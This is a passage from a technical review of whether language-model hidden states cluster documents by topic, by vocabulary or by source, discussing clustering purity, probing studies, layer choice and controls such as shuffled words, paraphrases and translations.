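|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large | 85.6 | 68.6 | 87.6 |
| DistilBERT | 83.7 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 69.9 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.1 | 70.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 37.8 | 84.8 |
| XLNet | 55.7 | 30.4 | 68.2 |
| word2vec | 53.7 | 45.9 | 68.1 |

Two further baselines scored much lower. With five clusters, LDA reached 24.31 per cent and random assignment 15.08 per cent. But purity can't fall below 20 per cent when there are five labels, and random clusters of this size should score about 21 per cent, so Aharoni and Goldberg must have scored the random baseline another way. If they did the same for LDA, its score isn't comparable with BERT's either. They also note that LDA learned only from the sentences in the experiment, while the other methods were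 pretrained.

The word2vec baseline doesn't use word order or context, yet it groups more than half of the sentences correctly with five clusters. With fifteen clusters it reaches 73.4 per cent, slightly more than XLNet. So word choice alone produces a good part of the grouping, though BERT-base scores 34 points higher than word2vec with five clusters.

The five-cluster scores also depend somewhat on where the clustering starts. Over five runs, the reported spread was 6.1 points for BERT-large and 7.1 for DistilBERT, but about 0.3 and 0.9 with ten clusters. When there are exactly as many clusters as collections, a run that merges two collections and splits a third can lose up to 20 points. Extra clusters reduce this risk, which is probably one reason GPT-2's score rises 14 points when the number of clusters doubles.

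### Why PCA nearly doubled GPT-2's score

GPT-2 is the closest of these models to current chatbots, and without PCA its vectors appeared to contain almost no domain clusters. Aharoni and Goldberg concluded from this difference that the two kinds of model encode the information very differently, but they didn't investigate the cause, which may lie in how a Gaussian mixture is fitted.

Standard software starts the mixture from k-means clusters and then lets texts move to whichever cloud fits them better. Suppose the five starting clusters have 2,000 sentences each, the vectors have 768 numbers, as in BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, and each cloud can take any shape. Measured in units of the cloud's spread, the squared distance from a cloud to the sentences used to fit it averages exactly 768. For new sentences from the same distribution, it averages about 1,250, because a cloud with so many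 free parameters also fits chance features of its members. Every sentence therefore seems to fit the cluster it started in far better, even if another would be just as good, so hardly any sentence moves and the mixture ends up close to the k-means clusters.

If PCA first reduces each vector to 50 numbers, the two distances are 50 and about 51. These are close enough for sentences to switch freely between clusters, so the mixture model can find groups that k-means missed.

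On this account, BERT-base scores well without PCA because the largest differences between its vectors correspond to the five collections. In GPT-2, the largest differences correspond to something else, and the differences between collections are smaller and have little effect on k-means. GPT-2's last layer would then contain information about the collections, but its vectors would not be arranged by collection, which is a weaker claim than the one usually made for BERT.

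Aharoni and Goldberg also argue that models such as BERT beat models that predict words in sequence because BERT uses the whole sentence to compute each hidden state. This explanation fits GPT-2 well but XLNet less well. XLNet had the lowest score of the pretrained models, even though it learns to predict words in many different orders and so also uses context from both sides.

### Translation models and whole documents

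Aharoni and Goldberg used only the last layer and only single sentences. The sentences that ended up in the wrong cluster tended to be short, averaging 11.6 tokens against 20.5 in the whole corpus. Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021), in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, looked at every layer and at longer texts. They trained their own translation models, from English to Estonian and from German to English, on about two million sentences from four collections: European Parliament speeches, documents about medicines, film subtitles and European Union law. Each model has a six-layer encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation.

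At each layer, the hidden states of each sentence were averaged, and the averages were grouped into four clusters with k-means. The collections were poorly separated in the embeddings, before the first layer, and better separated as depth increased. The clusters from all six encoder layers matched the collections much better than those from any layer of XLM-R, a BERT-like model that covers 100 languages.

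The clusters matched the collections slightly better after one pass through the training data than after sixty, even though the early version translated worse. Better clusters therefore may not always mean a better model. Del and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns which words are common in which collection and later moves towards more abstract representations.

They then clustered the full dataset, using the fourth encoder layer of the translation models and a middle layer of XLM-R. To represent a document, they averaged the vectors of its sentences. Purity on held-out test data, in per cent, was:

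| Model and language pair | Sentences | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English to Estonian | 70.7 | 99.1 |
| XLM-R, same English texts | 50.1 | 70.1 |
| Translation model, German to English | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| XLM-R, same German texts | 48.6 | 95.2 |

Averaging over a whole document raises every score by at least 20 points. Del and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. The first is that single sentences may cluster by superficial properties that average out over a document, and both models did produce a cluster of very short sentences, about four tokens long. The second is that the vocabulary typical of a collection may be missing from many single sentences but appear reliably in a document. The first section's calculation with shared components and noise predicts the same gain under either explanation. It also predicts that averaging will make anything else the sentences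 of a file have in common clearer, such as layout or a translator's habits, so a purity of 99 per cent does not necessarily mean that the clusters match topics.

The comparison is a little unfair to XLM-R, because the translation models had trained on these collections. XLM-R's sentence scores also fall far below the 79 to 88 per cent that Aharoni and Goldberg reported for BERT and its relatives. Purity depends heavily on how different the collections are, so the gap may be partly because two of the four here, parliamentary speeches and European Union law, resemble each other. The sentence clusters often mixed these two.

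### Exam questions in 57 subjects

Doimo and colleagues used MMLU, a collection whose texts are much more alike in form. It contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Every question has four options labelled A to D, so it is much harder to tell two questions apart by layout than it is to tell subtitles from legislation. They ran up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in all, through six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

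Doimo and colleagues used the hidden state of each prompt's last token, where the model predicts its answer, rather than an average over tokens. The sample prompt on their slides ends with "Answer:", so the last token is the same for every question. The vectors are therefore identical before the first layer, and any later difference between them must come from what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. This means the clusters can't be explained by the last token itself belonging to the subject's vocabulary. However, attention could still be bringing in little more than a blend of the words in the question.

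Doimo and colleagues varied the number of solved example questions before the real one and used density-peak clustering. In Llama 3 8B, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects rose from below 0.27 with no examples to 0.82 with five. At layer 4, where the match was close to its best, more than 80 per cent of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject. With five examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.72 and Mistral 7B reached 0.63, although the appendix gives lower values for their best layers, 0.65 and 0.53.

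Clusters for related subjects were also close together. Doimo and colleagues measured the similarity of two clusters by the density of the region between them, and used this to arrange the clusters in a tree. In Llama 3 8B with five examples, the tree had separate branches for medicine and biology; philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes; mathematics, physics and chemistry; and machine learning and computer science. The other models produced similar trees.

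Clusters by subject appear in the first half of the network. With five examples, the ARI in Llama 3 8B has a single sharp peak around layers 3 and 4 of 32. With one or two examples, it peaks between layers 3 and 9, and with none, it stays low and flat until about layer 13. Near layer 16, the number of clusters drops from 60–70 to 10–20, which is too few to separate 57 subjects.

In some models, the questions then cluster by answer instead of by subject. In Llama 3 70B with examples in the prompt, about 80 per cent of the questions form five large clusters between layers 40 and 77, and in four of these clusters more than 90 per cent of the questions have the same answer letter. The ARI between the clusters and the answers is 0.35 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on MMLU questions has a similar effect, with an ARI of about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B and 0.45 in Llama 3 70B.

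But Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning doesn't form these answer clusters. With five examples, one cluster contains 70 per cent of the questions in the last layers, and the ARI with the answers stays below 0.05. The model still answers about 65 per cent of the questions correctly, nearly as many as after fine-tuning. So the subject clusters disappear in the later layers whether or not answer clusters replace them, and a model can answer well without either kind of cluster there.

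### Do the example questions create the clusters?

The jump from 0.27 to 0.82 can be explained by repeated text in the prompts, without a better grasp of the subject. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a part of MMLU that has only five questions per subject. With five examples in the prompt, every chemistry prompt contains the same five chemistry questions, possibly in a different order, followed by a new one. About five-sixths of the text is identical within a subject, while prompts on different subjects share only the standard phrases. Attention that only averaged over the prompt would therefore give the chemistry prompts similar representations.

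Each prompt may also give away its subject by naming it. The sample prompt with two examples in Doimo and colleagues' slides begins by introducing multiple-choice questions "about abstract algebra", but the other prompts may differ.

Giving each question five examples from another subject would test whether the clusters follow the question or the examples. Giving every question different examples from its own subject would keep the helpful context but remove the shared text. Neither control appears in the main results or the appendices. The appendix repeats the experiment on about 6,700 questions from other datasets, and the ARI again exceeds 0.8 with examples in the prompt. This shows that the result isn't peculiar to MMLU, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the question.

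Some of the other results fit the objection. With five examples, Llama 2 7B has a higher ARI (0.76) than Llama 3 70B, although it answers only 46 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 3 70B answers 79 per cent. If the clusters reflected how well a model recognises subjects, we would expect the opposite order. The five examples also at least triple Llama 3 8B's ARI, but raise its accuracy only from 62 to 65 per cent.

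The tree of related subjects is harder to explain by identical example text, because machine learning and computer science are on the same branch but have no example questions in common. The examples could still contribute, since the two subjects share vocabulary and the five example questions add more of it to each prompt. But clusters from the same broad field also tended to be close together when the prompt had no examples, which is better evidence that the arrangement comes from the questions themselves.

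The scores without examples are therefore the ones to rely on, and they vary with the threshold that decides whether two density peaks are really separate. For Llama 3 8B, Doimo and colleagues report:

| Threshold | Clusters, no examples | ARI, no examples | Clusters, five examples | ARI, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.28 | 110 | 0.72 |
| 1.6 (default) | 34 | 0.15 | 77 | 0.82 |
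| 4 | 13 | 0.02 | 57 | 0.81 |

In the main results, the model scores about 0.25 without examples at the default threshold, so some variation is unexplained here too. With five examples, the clusters remain at any reasonable threshold, as expected for near-copies of the same text. Without examples, a strict threshold merges questions from 47 subjects into one cluster.

Still, the clusters have more structure than an ARI of 0.15 might suggest. At the default threshold, one of the 34 clusters mixes 26 subjects, and a large mixed cluster lowers the ARI sharply because it contains so many pairs of questions from different subjects. If all 57 subjects had the same number of questions, and 26 of them shared one cluster while the other 31 each had a perfect cluster of their own, the ARI would be only 0.12. The actual clusters aren't that clean, but many group related subjects. One contains American,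 European and world history, another high-school and college chemistry, and a third microeconomics, macroeconomics and econometrics.

Moral scenarios, professional law and professional medicine are among the few subjects that keep their own cluster even at the strictest threshold. Their questions have very distinctive formats in MMLU. For instance, the moral-scenario questions all follow one template. So using only exam questions doesn't keep the form of the text completely constant. The clearest evidence from this experiment is for partial clusters in the early layers, and some of these may reflect the style of the question.

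The scores without examples tend to be higher in more accurate models. They are about 0.25 in the two Llama 3 models, which answer 62 and 75 per cent of the questions correctly without help, and below 0.18 in Mistral 7B and the two smaller Llama 2 models, which answer no more than 56 per cent correctly. This comparison excludes Llama 2 70B, which answers about 66 per cent correctly. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if part of the grouping came from recognising the subject.

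### Which layers are best for averaged representations?

The early peak in these models may be specific to the last token. That token's hidden state has to become a prediction of the answer, so information about the answer letter probably replaces information about the subject. An average over all tokens isn't tied to a single prediction in this way, and recent results for averaged representations are different and less clear.

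The broadest survey of layers is *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), in which Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of every layer in 25 models, using 13 datasets. The best layer depended strongly on how they turned a text into one vector. It was in the first third of the network in 61.1 per cent of runs with mean pooling, but in the last third in 66.8 per cent of runs that used the hidden state of BERT's summary token.

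Their explanation is that averaging uses evidence in individual tokens, which is available early, while a single token's vector contains that evidence only after attention has gathered it. That seems right, and it means that a mean-pooled vector that scores well on topic in the first few layers may contain little more than the text's vocabulary. It also makes the early peak in Llama's last token more surprising. One difference is that attention can keep adding information to BERT's summary token until the final layer, while Llama's later layers have to use the last token to predict the next word.

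This survey has two gaps for our purposes. Of its four datasets for classifying single texts, only AG News, a collection of news items, is labeled by broad subject area. Batra and colleagues tested the GPT-style models only on multiple-choice questions, so their results on pooling and classification come from other kinds of models.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including GPT-style ones, on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text representations. Some of these tasks use k-means to recover labels such as the field of a research paper, which is close to clustering by topic. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent depending on the model, and the best layer was often around the middle.

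To explain this, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the hidden states of a single text spread out at each layer. They stack the hidden states into a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and take the entropy of their relative sizes:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all the tokens' hidden states point in the same direction, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the entropy $S$ is 0. If they spread evenly over 100 directions, $S$ is log 100, or about 4.6. In Pythia, a GPT-style model, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. In BERT it stays high throughout, and in Mamba, which has no attention, it changes little with depth. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression, in which the middle layers discard detail about individual tokens and keep what matters for the whole text. In their interpretation,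 the last layers then specialise in predicting the next word.

This would fit well with the idea that all tokens share a topic component, since a strong shared component lowers the entropy. But a single token with a very large norm also lowers the entropy, by making one eigenvalue dominate the sum. The first token often has such a norm, so low entropy alone is weak evidence that the tokens have converged on a common subject.

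Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, also found low entropy in the middle layers of newer models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, but in these models it coincided with poor representations. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose through the early layers, fell at around 40 to 60 per cent of the model's depth, and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last one.

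Rizwan and colleagues report clustering separately, which makes their results more relevant to topic than an average over all tasks. They measure it with V-measure, which is the same as the NMI defined earlier. Clustering scores generally improved with depth, without the dip in the middle, although they jumped around from one layer to the next. The researchers attribute the jumps to k-means, which can reassign many texts after a small change in the vectors.

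Skean and colleagues' results point to the middle layers, while Rizwan and colleagues' results point to the later ones. The difference is probably due in part to the models. The detailed measurements in *Layer by Layer* come from Pythia and Mamba models with about 400 million parameters, which are older and smaller than most of those in the later study. The mix of tasks may also matter. For clustering by topic in a recent GPT-style model, Rizwan and colleagues' results seem the better guide, but they cover only two families of ordinary language models.

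Both groups agree that the last layer isn't reliably the best, so Aharoni and Goldberg may have underestimated some of their models. They noted that another layer might do better. But the difference is often modest. In the main comparison by Batra and colleagues, always choosing the best layer improved on the last layer by an average of 3.0 percentage points.

Reporting the highest ARI from all 32 layers inflates the score a little by chance, and it uses the labels that the clustering was supposed to do without. One remedy is to choose the layer on half of the texts and report the score on the other half. Batra and colleagues propose choosing the layer without labels, from geometric properties such as how many directions the vectors occupy. Their rule scored 1.2 points higher than always taking the last layer, out of a possible gain of 3.0.

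## Is it more than shared vocabulary?

Texts on the same subject share words, and the average of a text's embeddings, taken before the first layer, is a compressed version of its word counts. Court rulings and recipes would therefore have different averages even if the model had no layers. So averaged hidden states could cluster by subject even if the model represented nothing about a text's topic beyond the words it contains.

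### How far word counts go

Word counts alone can divide a large corpus into useful domains. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, wanted to train a separate "expert" language model on each part of a corpus that had no labels. They represented each document by its tf-idf scores, which count words but give more weight to rare ones. In the basic version, a word $w$ that occurs $n_{d,w}$ times in document $d$, and in $N_w$ of the $N$ documents overall, gets the score

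$$n_{d,w} \log \frac{N}{N_w}$$

They removed very common words, reduced the scores to 100 dimensions and ran a version of k-means that keeps the clusters equal in size. The clustering did not use a language model.

Together, the experts trained on these clusters predicted new text better than a single model trained with the same amount of computation. Experts trained on random clusters did worse than the single model, so the content of the clusters mattered. On a corpus with known sources, the word-count clusters worked slightly better than the source labels. But the clusters only partly matched human categories. In a collection of academic papers, most environmental science papers fell into one cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several. Gururangan and colleagues note that tf-idf assumes vocabulary defines a domain, but domains can be defined in other ways.

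*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2024) compared three kinds of average on the same short texts. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much comes from the words and how much from context.

The simplest average uses a random vector of 768 numbers for each token, so "flour" is no more similar to "dough" than to "defendant". Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles, so two averages are similar only to the extent that the texts contain the same tokens. If two texts have ten different tokens each and share three, their cosine similarity is about 0.3.

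For the second average, they represented each token by one fixed vector, the mean of its BERT hidden states across a large Wikipedia corpus. These vectors reflect how a word is typically used, so "flour" and "dough" can be close together, but they contain no information about the particular sentence being read. The third average used BERT's ordinary hidden states, which do depend on the sentence.

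On news titles from four topics, k-means put 43.4 per cent of the texts in the right group with random vectors, 83.8 per cent with fixed vectors and 86.8 per cent with hidden states in context. On web search snippets from eight groups, the figures were 36.6, 74.2 and 82.9 per cent. Fixed vectors, which capture which words are related, therefore scored about 40 points higher than random ones on both datasets. Context added another 3 points on the titles and 9 on the snippets. The scores depend on how the tokens are weighted and the vectors rescaled, and the comparison uses the best results, so a difference of 3 points means little.

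On question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, random vectors scored 70.6 and BERT scored 59.9. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius suggest that BERT may handle code-like text badly because it saw little of it in training, and that a few keywords are enough to sort these titles. In such cases, a contextual model can make the keywords harder to distinguish.

### The probes in *Deep de Finetti*

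*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether language models represent topic mixtures. It is named after a theorem about sequences whose order doesn't matter, which gave the researchers reason to expect that a model would learn to infer topics by predicting the next word.

They first fitted LDA to a collection of documents, with either 20 or 100 topics. This gave every document a topic mixture. They then ran the documents through a language model, averaged each document's final-layer hidden states into a vector $m$, and trained a linear probe to predict the mixture from $m$. The probe computes one score per topic and converts the scores into shares $g_k(m)$ that add up to 1. If $\theta_k$ is the share that LDA gives to topic $k$, training minimises

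$$-\sum_k \theta_k \log g_k(m)$$

averaged over the documents. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The main score is accuracy, the share of held-out documents for which the probe and LDA agree on the largest topic.

Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 and messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. As a control, they also probed a GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

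| Model | WikiText, 20 topics | WikiText, 100 topics | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 86.7 | 73.9 | 61.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.3 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 43.3 |
| BERT | 84.9 | 72.4 | 56.3 | 38.6 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 58.1 | 32.9 | 27.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing among 20 topics would score 5 per cent, so the trained models contain much of the information in LDA's mixtures. But an untrained network also gets more than half of the Wikipedia articles right.

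The Wikipedia scores come from only 60 held-out articles, so each article accounts for 1.7 points and the sampling error for a trained model is about 4 points. This error is small compared with the 29-point gap between trained and untrained GPT-2, but too large to rank the trained models. The newsgroup scores come from 7,532 messages, so GPT-2's 5-point lead over BERT there is much more reliable. Model size hardly matters on these messages. Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but scores only about 1 point higher.

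*Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) found a similar gap between trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The probe predicted the topic proportions that a separate topic model had inferred from the same words. On news articles, a trained LSTM's hidden state explained 62 per cent of the variance in these proportions, against 13 per cent for an untrained one. The probe correctly predicted the largest topic in 34 per cent of cases with the trained LSTM, against 4 per cent with the untrained one. Part of this gap could reflect poor memory, because an untrained LSTM may also be bad at retaining earlier words. The GPT-2 control is less affected by this problem, because averaging over all tokens includes every word directly.

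### What the untrained network shows

An untrained GPT-2 starts from a random vector for each token, much like the simplest average that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius tested. Its layers then apply random transformations, which distort these vectors but don't erase the differences between them. So the average still contains a rough record of how often each word appears, and a probe can learn which directions go with which topic.

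Other work supports this explanation. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in trained and randomly initialised models. The random models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, above the chance level of 0.50. The paper attributes the excess to similarity between input embeddings that passes through the random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) averaged the hidden states of a random BERT over film reviews, and a simple probe could predict to some extent whether a review was positive. The paper therefore recommends testing every such result against a randomised version of the same network.

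But beating the untrained network doesn't show that a model uses more than vocabulary. Training gives related words similar embeddings, and it also changes the layers so that they use context. The 29 points on WikiText combine both effects. A better control would keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this in a study of sparse autoencoders, but *Deep de Finetti* includes only the fully random version.

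A probe given the full word counts would probably score higher than 58.1 per cent, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and an averaged vector of 768 numbers can't store a separate count for each. Zhang and colleagues also found that earlier layers encode the topic mixtures about as well as later ones, as we would expect if most of the information the probe uses were already in the embeddings.

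### Synthetic documents and the five-model control

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with known topics. They set up an LDA model by hand, with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and used it to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained a small transformer to predict the next word in these documents and a small BERT to fill in missing words, then tested whether probes could recover the topic mixture behind new documents. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how evenly the documents mixed their topics, and a more even mixture makes the largest topic harder to identify.

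They compared these two models with LDA itself and with a plain word embedder, which gives each word one fixed vector and has no other layers. Accuracy in per cent was:

| $\alpha$ | Transformer | BERT | Word embedder | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| 0.8 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 1.0 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |

The word embedder beats both language models at every setting. The comparison is a little unfair, because the embedder was trained directly on the topic mixtures, while the language models were trained only to predict words. But the result also follows from how the documents were generated. LDA draws each word independently once the mixture is fixed, so a document's word counts contain all the information it has about the mixture. These documents have no context in the ordinary sense, so they can't be used to test whether a model captures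 more than vocabulary.

The transformer's score is still evidence of how it stores information. The best summary for this model was the hidden state of the last token. The last word alone gives little information about a mixture of five topics, so attention must have collected evidence from many of the earlier words to reach 82.8 per cent. A model can thus represent the topic of a whole document at a single token even if it is only counting the document's words.

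Because the word embedder did so well, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the probes, rather than the transformers, had learned the topics. A transformer might only give each word a distinct vector, with the probe learning which words belong to which topic. To test this, they created five topic models, generated a dataset from each and trained a transformer on each dataset. They then probed every transformer on all five datasets. If the transformers only kept words distinct, a probe should do equally well on any of the datasets, because it can learn each dataset's assignment of words to topics by itself.

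The transformers did well only on the dataset they had trained on, though the difference was smaller for BERT. So the transformer had learned how words group together in its own training data, and the probe couldn't make up for the wrong grouping. That is good evidence that the network does more than pass on the identity of each word. The control rules out random vectors, but fixed word vectors, like those that reached 83.8 per cent on news titles, can also learn which words tend to occur together and might well pass the same test.

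### Topic accuracy and prediction

If a model uses topic to predict words, it should predict better where its hidden states reflect the topic better. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at 100 positions in the newsgroup messages and compared the probes' accuracy with GPT-2's perplexity at each position. Perplexity here measures how poorly a model predicts the next token and is unrelated to the t-SNE setting of the same name. Probe accuracy was higher at positions where perplexity was lower.

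The probe's accuracy and the model's perplexity could both improve simply because the model has read more of the message. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to about 700,000 tokens, controlling for each token's position and the message it came from. Perplexity was still 0.15 lower where the probe had the topic right. This effect is small compared with the starting value of 4.65, the 0.78 drop from the beginning of a message to its end, and the unexplained variation between tokens, which had a standard deviation of 3.22. With so many tokens, even a tiny effect is statistically significant.

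The regression also can't show the direction of influence. A passage full of typical vocabulary, such as hockey terms, may be easier both to predict and to assign to a topic, whether or not GPT-2 uses any representation of topic to make its predictions.

### What can an LDA target show?

LDA infers a document's topic mixture from its word counts and ignores word order. *Deep de Finetti* therefore measures how well hidden states reproduce a summary of word counts. A perfect score would still be compatible with the sceptic's view that averaged hidden states are little more than a record of vocabulary.

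Using LDA topics as the target can also lower a model's score when it identifies topics better than LDA does. Suppose an article describes a chess match in the language of war, with attacks, defences and sacrificed soldiers. LDA may assign much of it to a war topic. If a transformer's hidden states place it with games, the probe's prediction will tend to differ from LDA's, and the difference will count as an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LDA is unlikely to match the topics a language model arrives at, and suggest looking for a method that doesn't depend on a separate topic model.

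Human labels would avoid this circularity. 20 Newsgroups has them because each message was posted to a particular group, although a newsgroup is a source as well as a topic. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) feeds hidden states from a small language model into a topic model on the same collection and reports purity, averaged over several settings for the number of topics. Purity was 0.501 with hidden states from layer 6, 0.512 with layer 12 and 0.520 with the final layer, so more layers of context helped, but only by about 0.02.

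### Comparing hidden states with the input layer

The simplest way to separate vocabulary from context is to also average the same tokens' embeddings, taken before the first transformer layer, and cluster those averages. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which studies how language models relate word meanings, excludes the embedding layer from its analysis because the vectors there mainly reflect which word is present. That same property makes them a good baseline here. If clusters of hidden states match the subjects no better than clusters of embeddings do, there is no need to assume that context contributes to the match.

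Some of the earlier experiments pass this test. In Del and colleagues' translation models, the collections were separated poorly in the embeddings and better in deeper layers. BERT did much better than word2vec in Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment, which suggests the same thing, though the two systems also differ in their training data and vocabulary.

A plain average of the embeddings is a weak baseline, however, because words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any text and don't indicate its subject. If a layer merely gave rare words more weight, clusters would improve without any use of context. A fair baseline should therefore weight the embeddings by rarity, as tf-idf does. In tests by Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, choosing the best weighting and rescaling for random vectors raised average clustering accuracy from 36.3 to 49.5 per cent.

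### Shuffled words and ambiguous words

Another test is to shuffle the words of each text before the model reads it. The vocabulary stays the same, so any change in the averages must come from word order.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared intact, paraphrased and shuffled versions of 750 sentences, using averaged hidden states from the second-to-last layer. They measured whether the same sentences are similar in two models by computing the rank correlation between the distances in one model and those in the other. The correlation was 0.47 when both models read intact sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model read paraphrases instead, but to 0.22 with shuffled sentences.

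The differences between layers fit a gradual move from words to meaning. In the first layer, shuffled sentences matched the intact ones nearly as well as intact sentences matched each other, and better than paraphrases did. Deeper in the network, paraphrases matched better and shuffled sentences matched worse. This suggests that averaged hidden states in the later layers reflect much more than word counts.

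*ReverseEOL* (2026) found a milder effect with a different measure. It compared language models' embeddings of texts with their embeddings of the same texts after the words were shuffled or reversed. The similarity was 0.67 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the prompt used to produce the embedding changed, the similarity stayed above 0.90.

Neither study clustered shuffled documents by topic. Shuffling a sentence can change its average in ways that may have little to do with topic. The change may mainly reflect that the text is no longer grammatical. A shuffled article about kidney disease is still recognisably about kidney disease, so it could stay in the same topic cluster even if its position within the cluster changed a lot.

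If topic clusters survived shuffling, that wouldn't prove that they reflect only shared vocabulary. Shuffling removes word order, but the words in a text still provide context for each other. In a shuffled text about rivers, "bank" still appears with "reeds" and "flood", and attention can use those words to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank.

Ambiguous words can test for this use of context. For example, one can compare only the hidden states over the word "cell" in texts on biology, prisons and batteries. The word's embedding is the same in every text, so any grouping by subject must come from the surrounding words. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses a related test, Word-in-Context, in which a classifier receives the final-layer hidden states of one word in two sentences and predicts whether the word has the same meaning in both. This tests word sense, which is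 narrower than subject.

### Paraphrases and translations

Paraphrasing, unlike shuffling, keeps a text's meaning and changes its words. Tests with paraphrases show that vocabulary still affects averaged vectors at every depth. Rizwan and colleagues built sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Averages from the upper layers passed more often, but no layer passed every time. Even models trained to produce text embeddings had trouble when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things.

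*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) made the test stricter by choosing sentence pairs so that paraphrases shared as many words as non-paraphrases. The score is the chance that a paraphrase pair ranks above a non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The similarity between the two sentences' averages, computed separately, scored only 0.57 to 0.64 across a range of language models. When the model read both sentences in one prompt, a probe on the last token reached 0.90 to 0.96 in most of the newer models.

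These failures are weaker evidence against topic clusters than they seem. "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" mean different things but have the same topic, so a good representation of topic should place them close together. Averaged vectors may capture the things a text mentions much better than its claims about them, and that may be enough to identify its topic. Deng's results on pairs of Quora questions seem to support this. Separately computed vectors did better there, at 0.72 to 0.77, which Deng attributes to duplicate questions sharing a topic. But when each question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, so some of the earlier success probably came from clues in the individual questions.

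English paraphrases usually keep some of the original words, especially names. Translating into another script removes nearly all of this overlap. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took about 2,000 English sentences, with paraphrases and translations into six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. They ran all of these through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and represented each sentence by its last three tokens. Their score for the similarity between two sets is 1 if every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both and 0 if the sets are unrelated.

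Similarity between the hidden states of originals and paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and averaging over tokens increased it. Translations showed a similar pattern. Acevedo and colleagues then averaged the hidden states of each sentence's six translations and removed the direction of this average from the English original and its paraphrase. Their similarity dropped sharply. The removed direction came entirely from other languages, so shared English words can't explain the drop.

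This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hidden states hold content beyond shared vocabulary, but it concerns the meaning of single sentences, not the subject of documents. It is also consistent with a weaker version of the sceptical view, in which the model translates each word separately into a common code and adds up the results. Translations would then be similar even if the model didn't represent the meaning of the whole sentence. The low scores in the early layers show only that such a code isn't present from the start. Shuffling the words within each translation would test this explanation, because similarity that comes from a word-by-word code should remain after shuffling.

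## Do the clusters follow subject matter, or genre and source?

The five collections that Aharoni and Goldberg clustered differ in topic, genre and source at once, so high cluster purity can't show which of the three the clusters follow. Del and colleagues' four collections have the same problem. Ruling out shared vocabulary doesn't solve it, because film dialogue keeps its genre when translated into Arabic.

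The sources in such collections can also be very easy to tell apart. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small transformer to identify which of six sources a text came from, including GitHub, Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange. It was right 98.25 per cent of the time. Program code looks nothing like an encyclopedia article, so a high score on a collection like this is weak evidence that a model separates texts by topic.

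### The misplaced sentences

With five clusters, BERT-base put about 1,230 of the 10,000 sentences in the wrong cluster. These errors are informative because a sentence's subject sometimes fits a different cluster than the collection it comes from.

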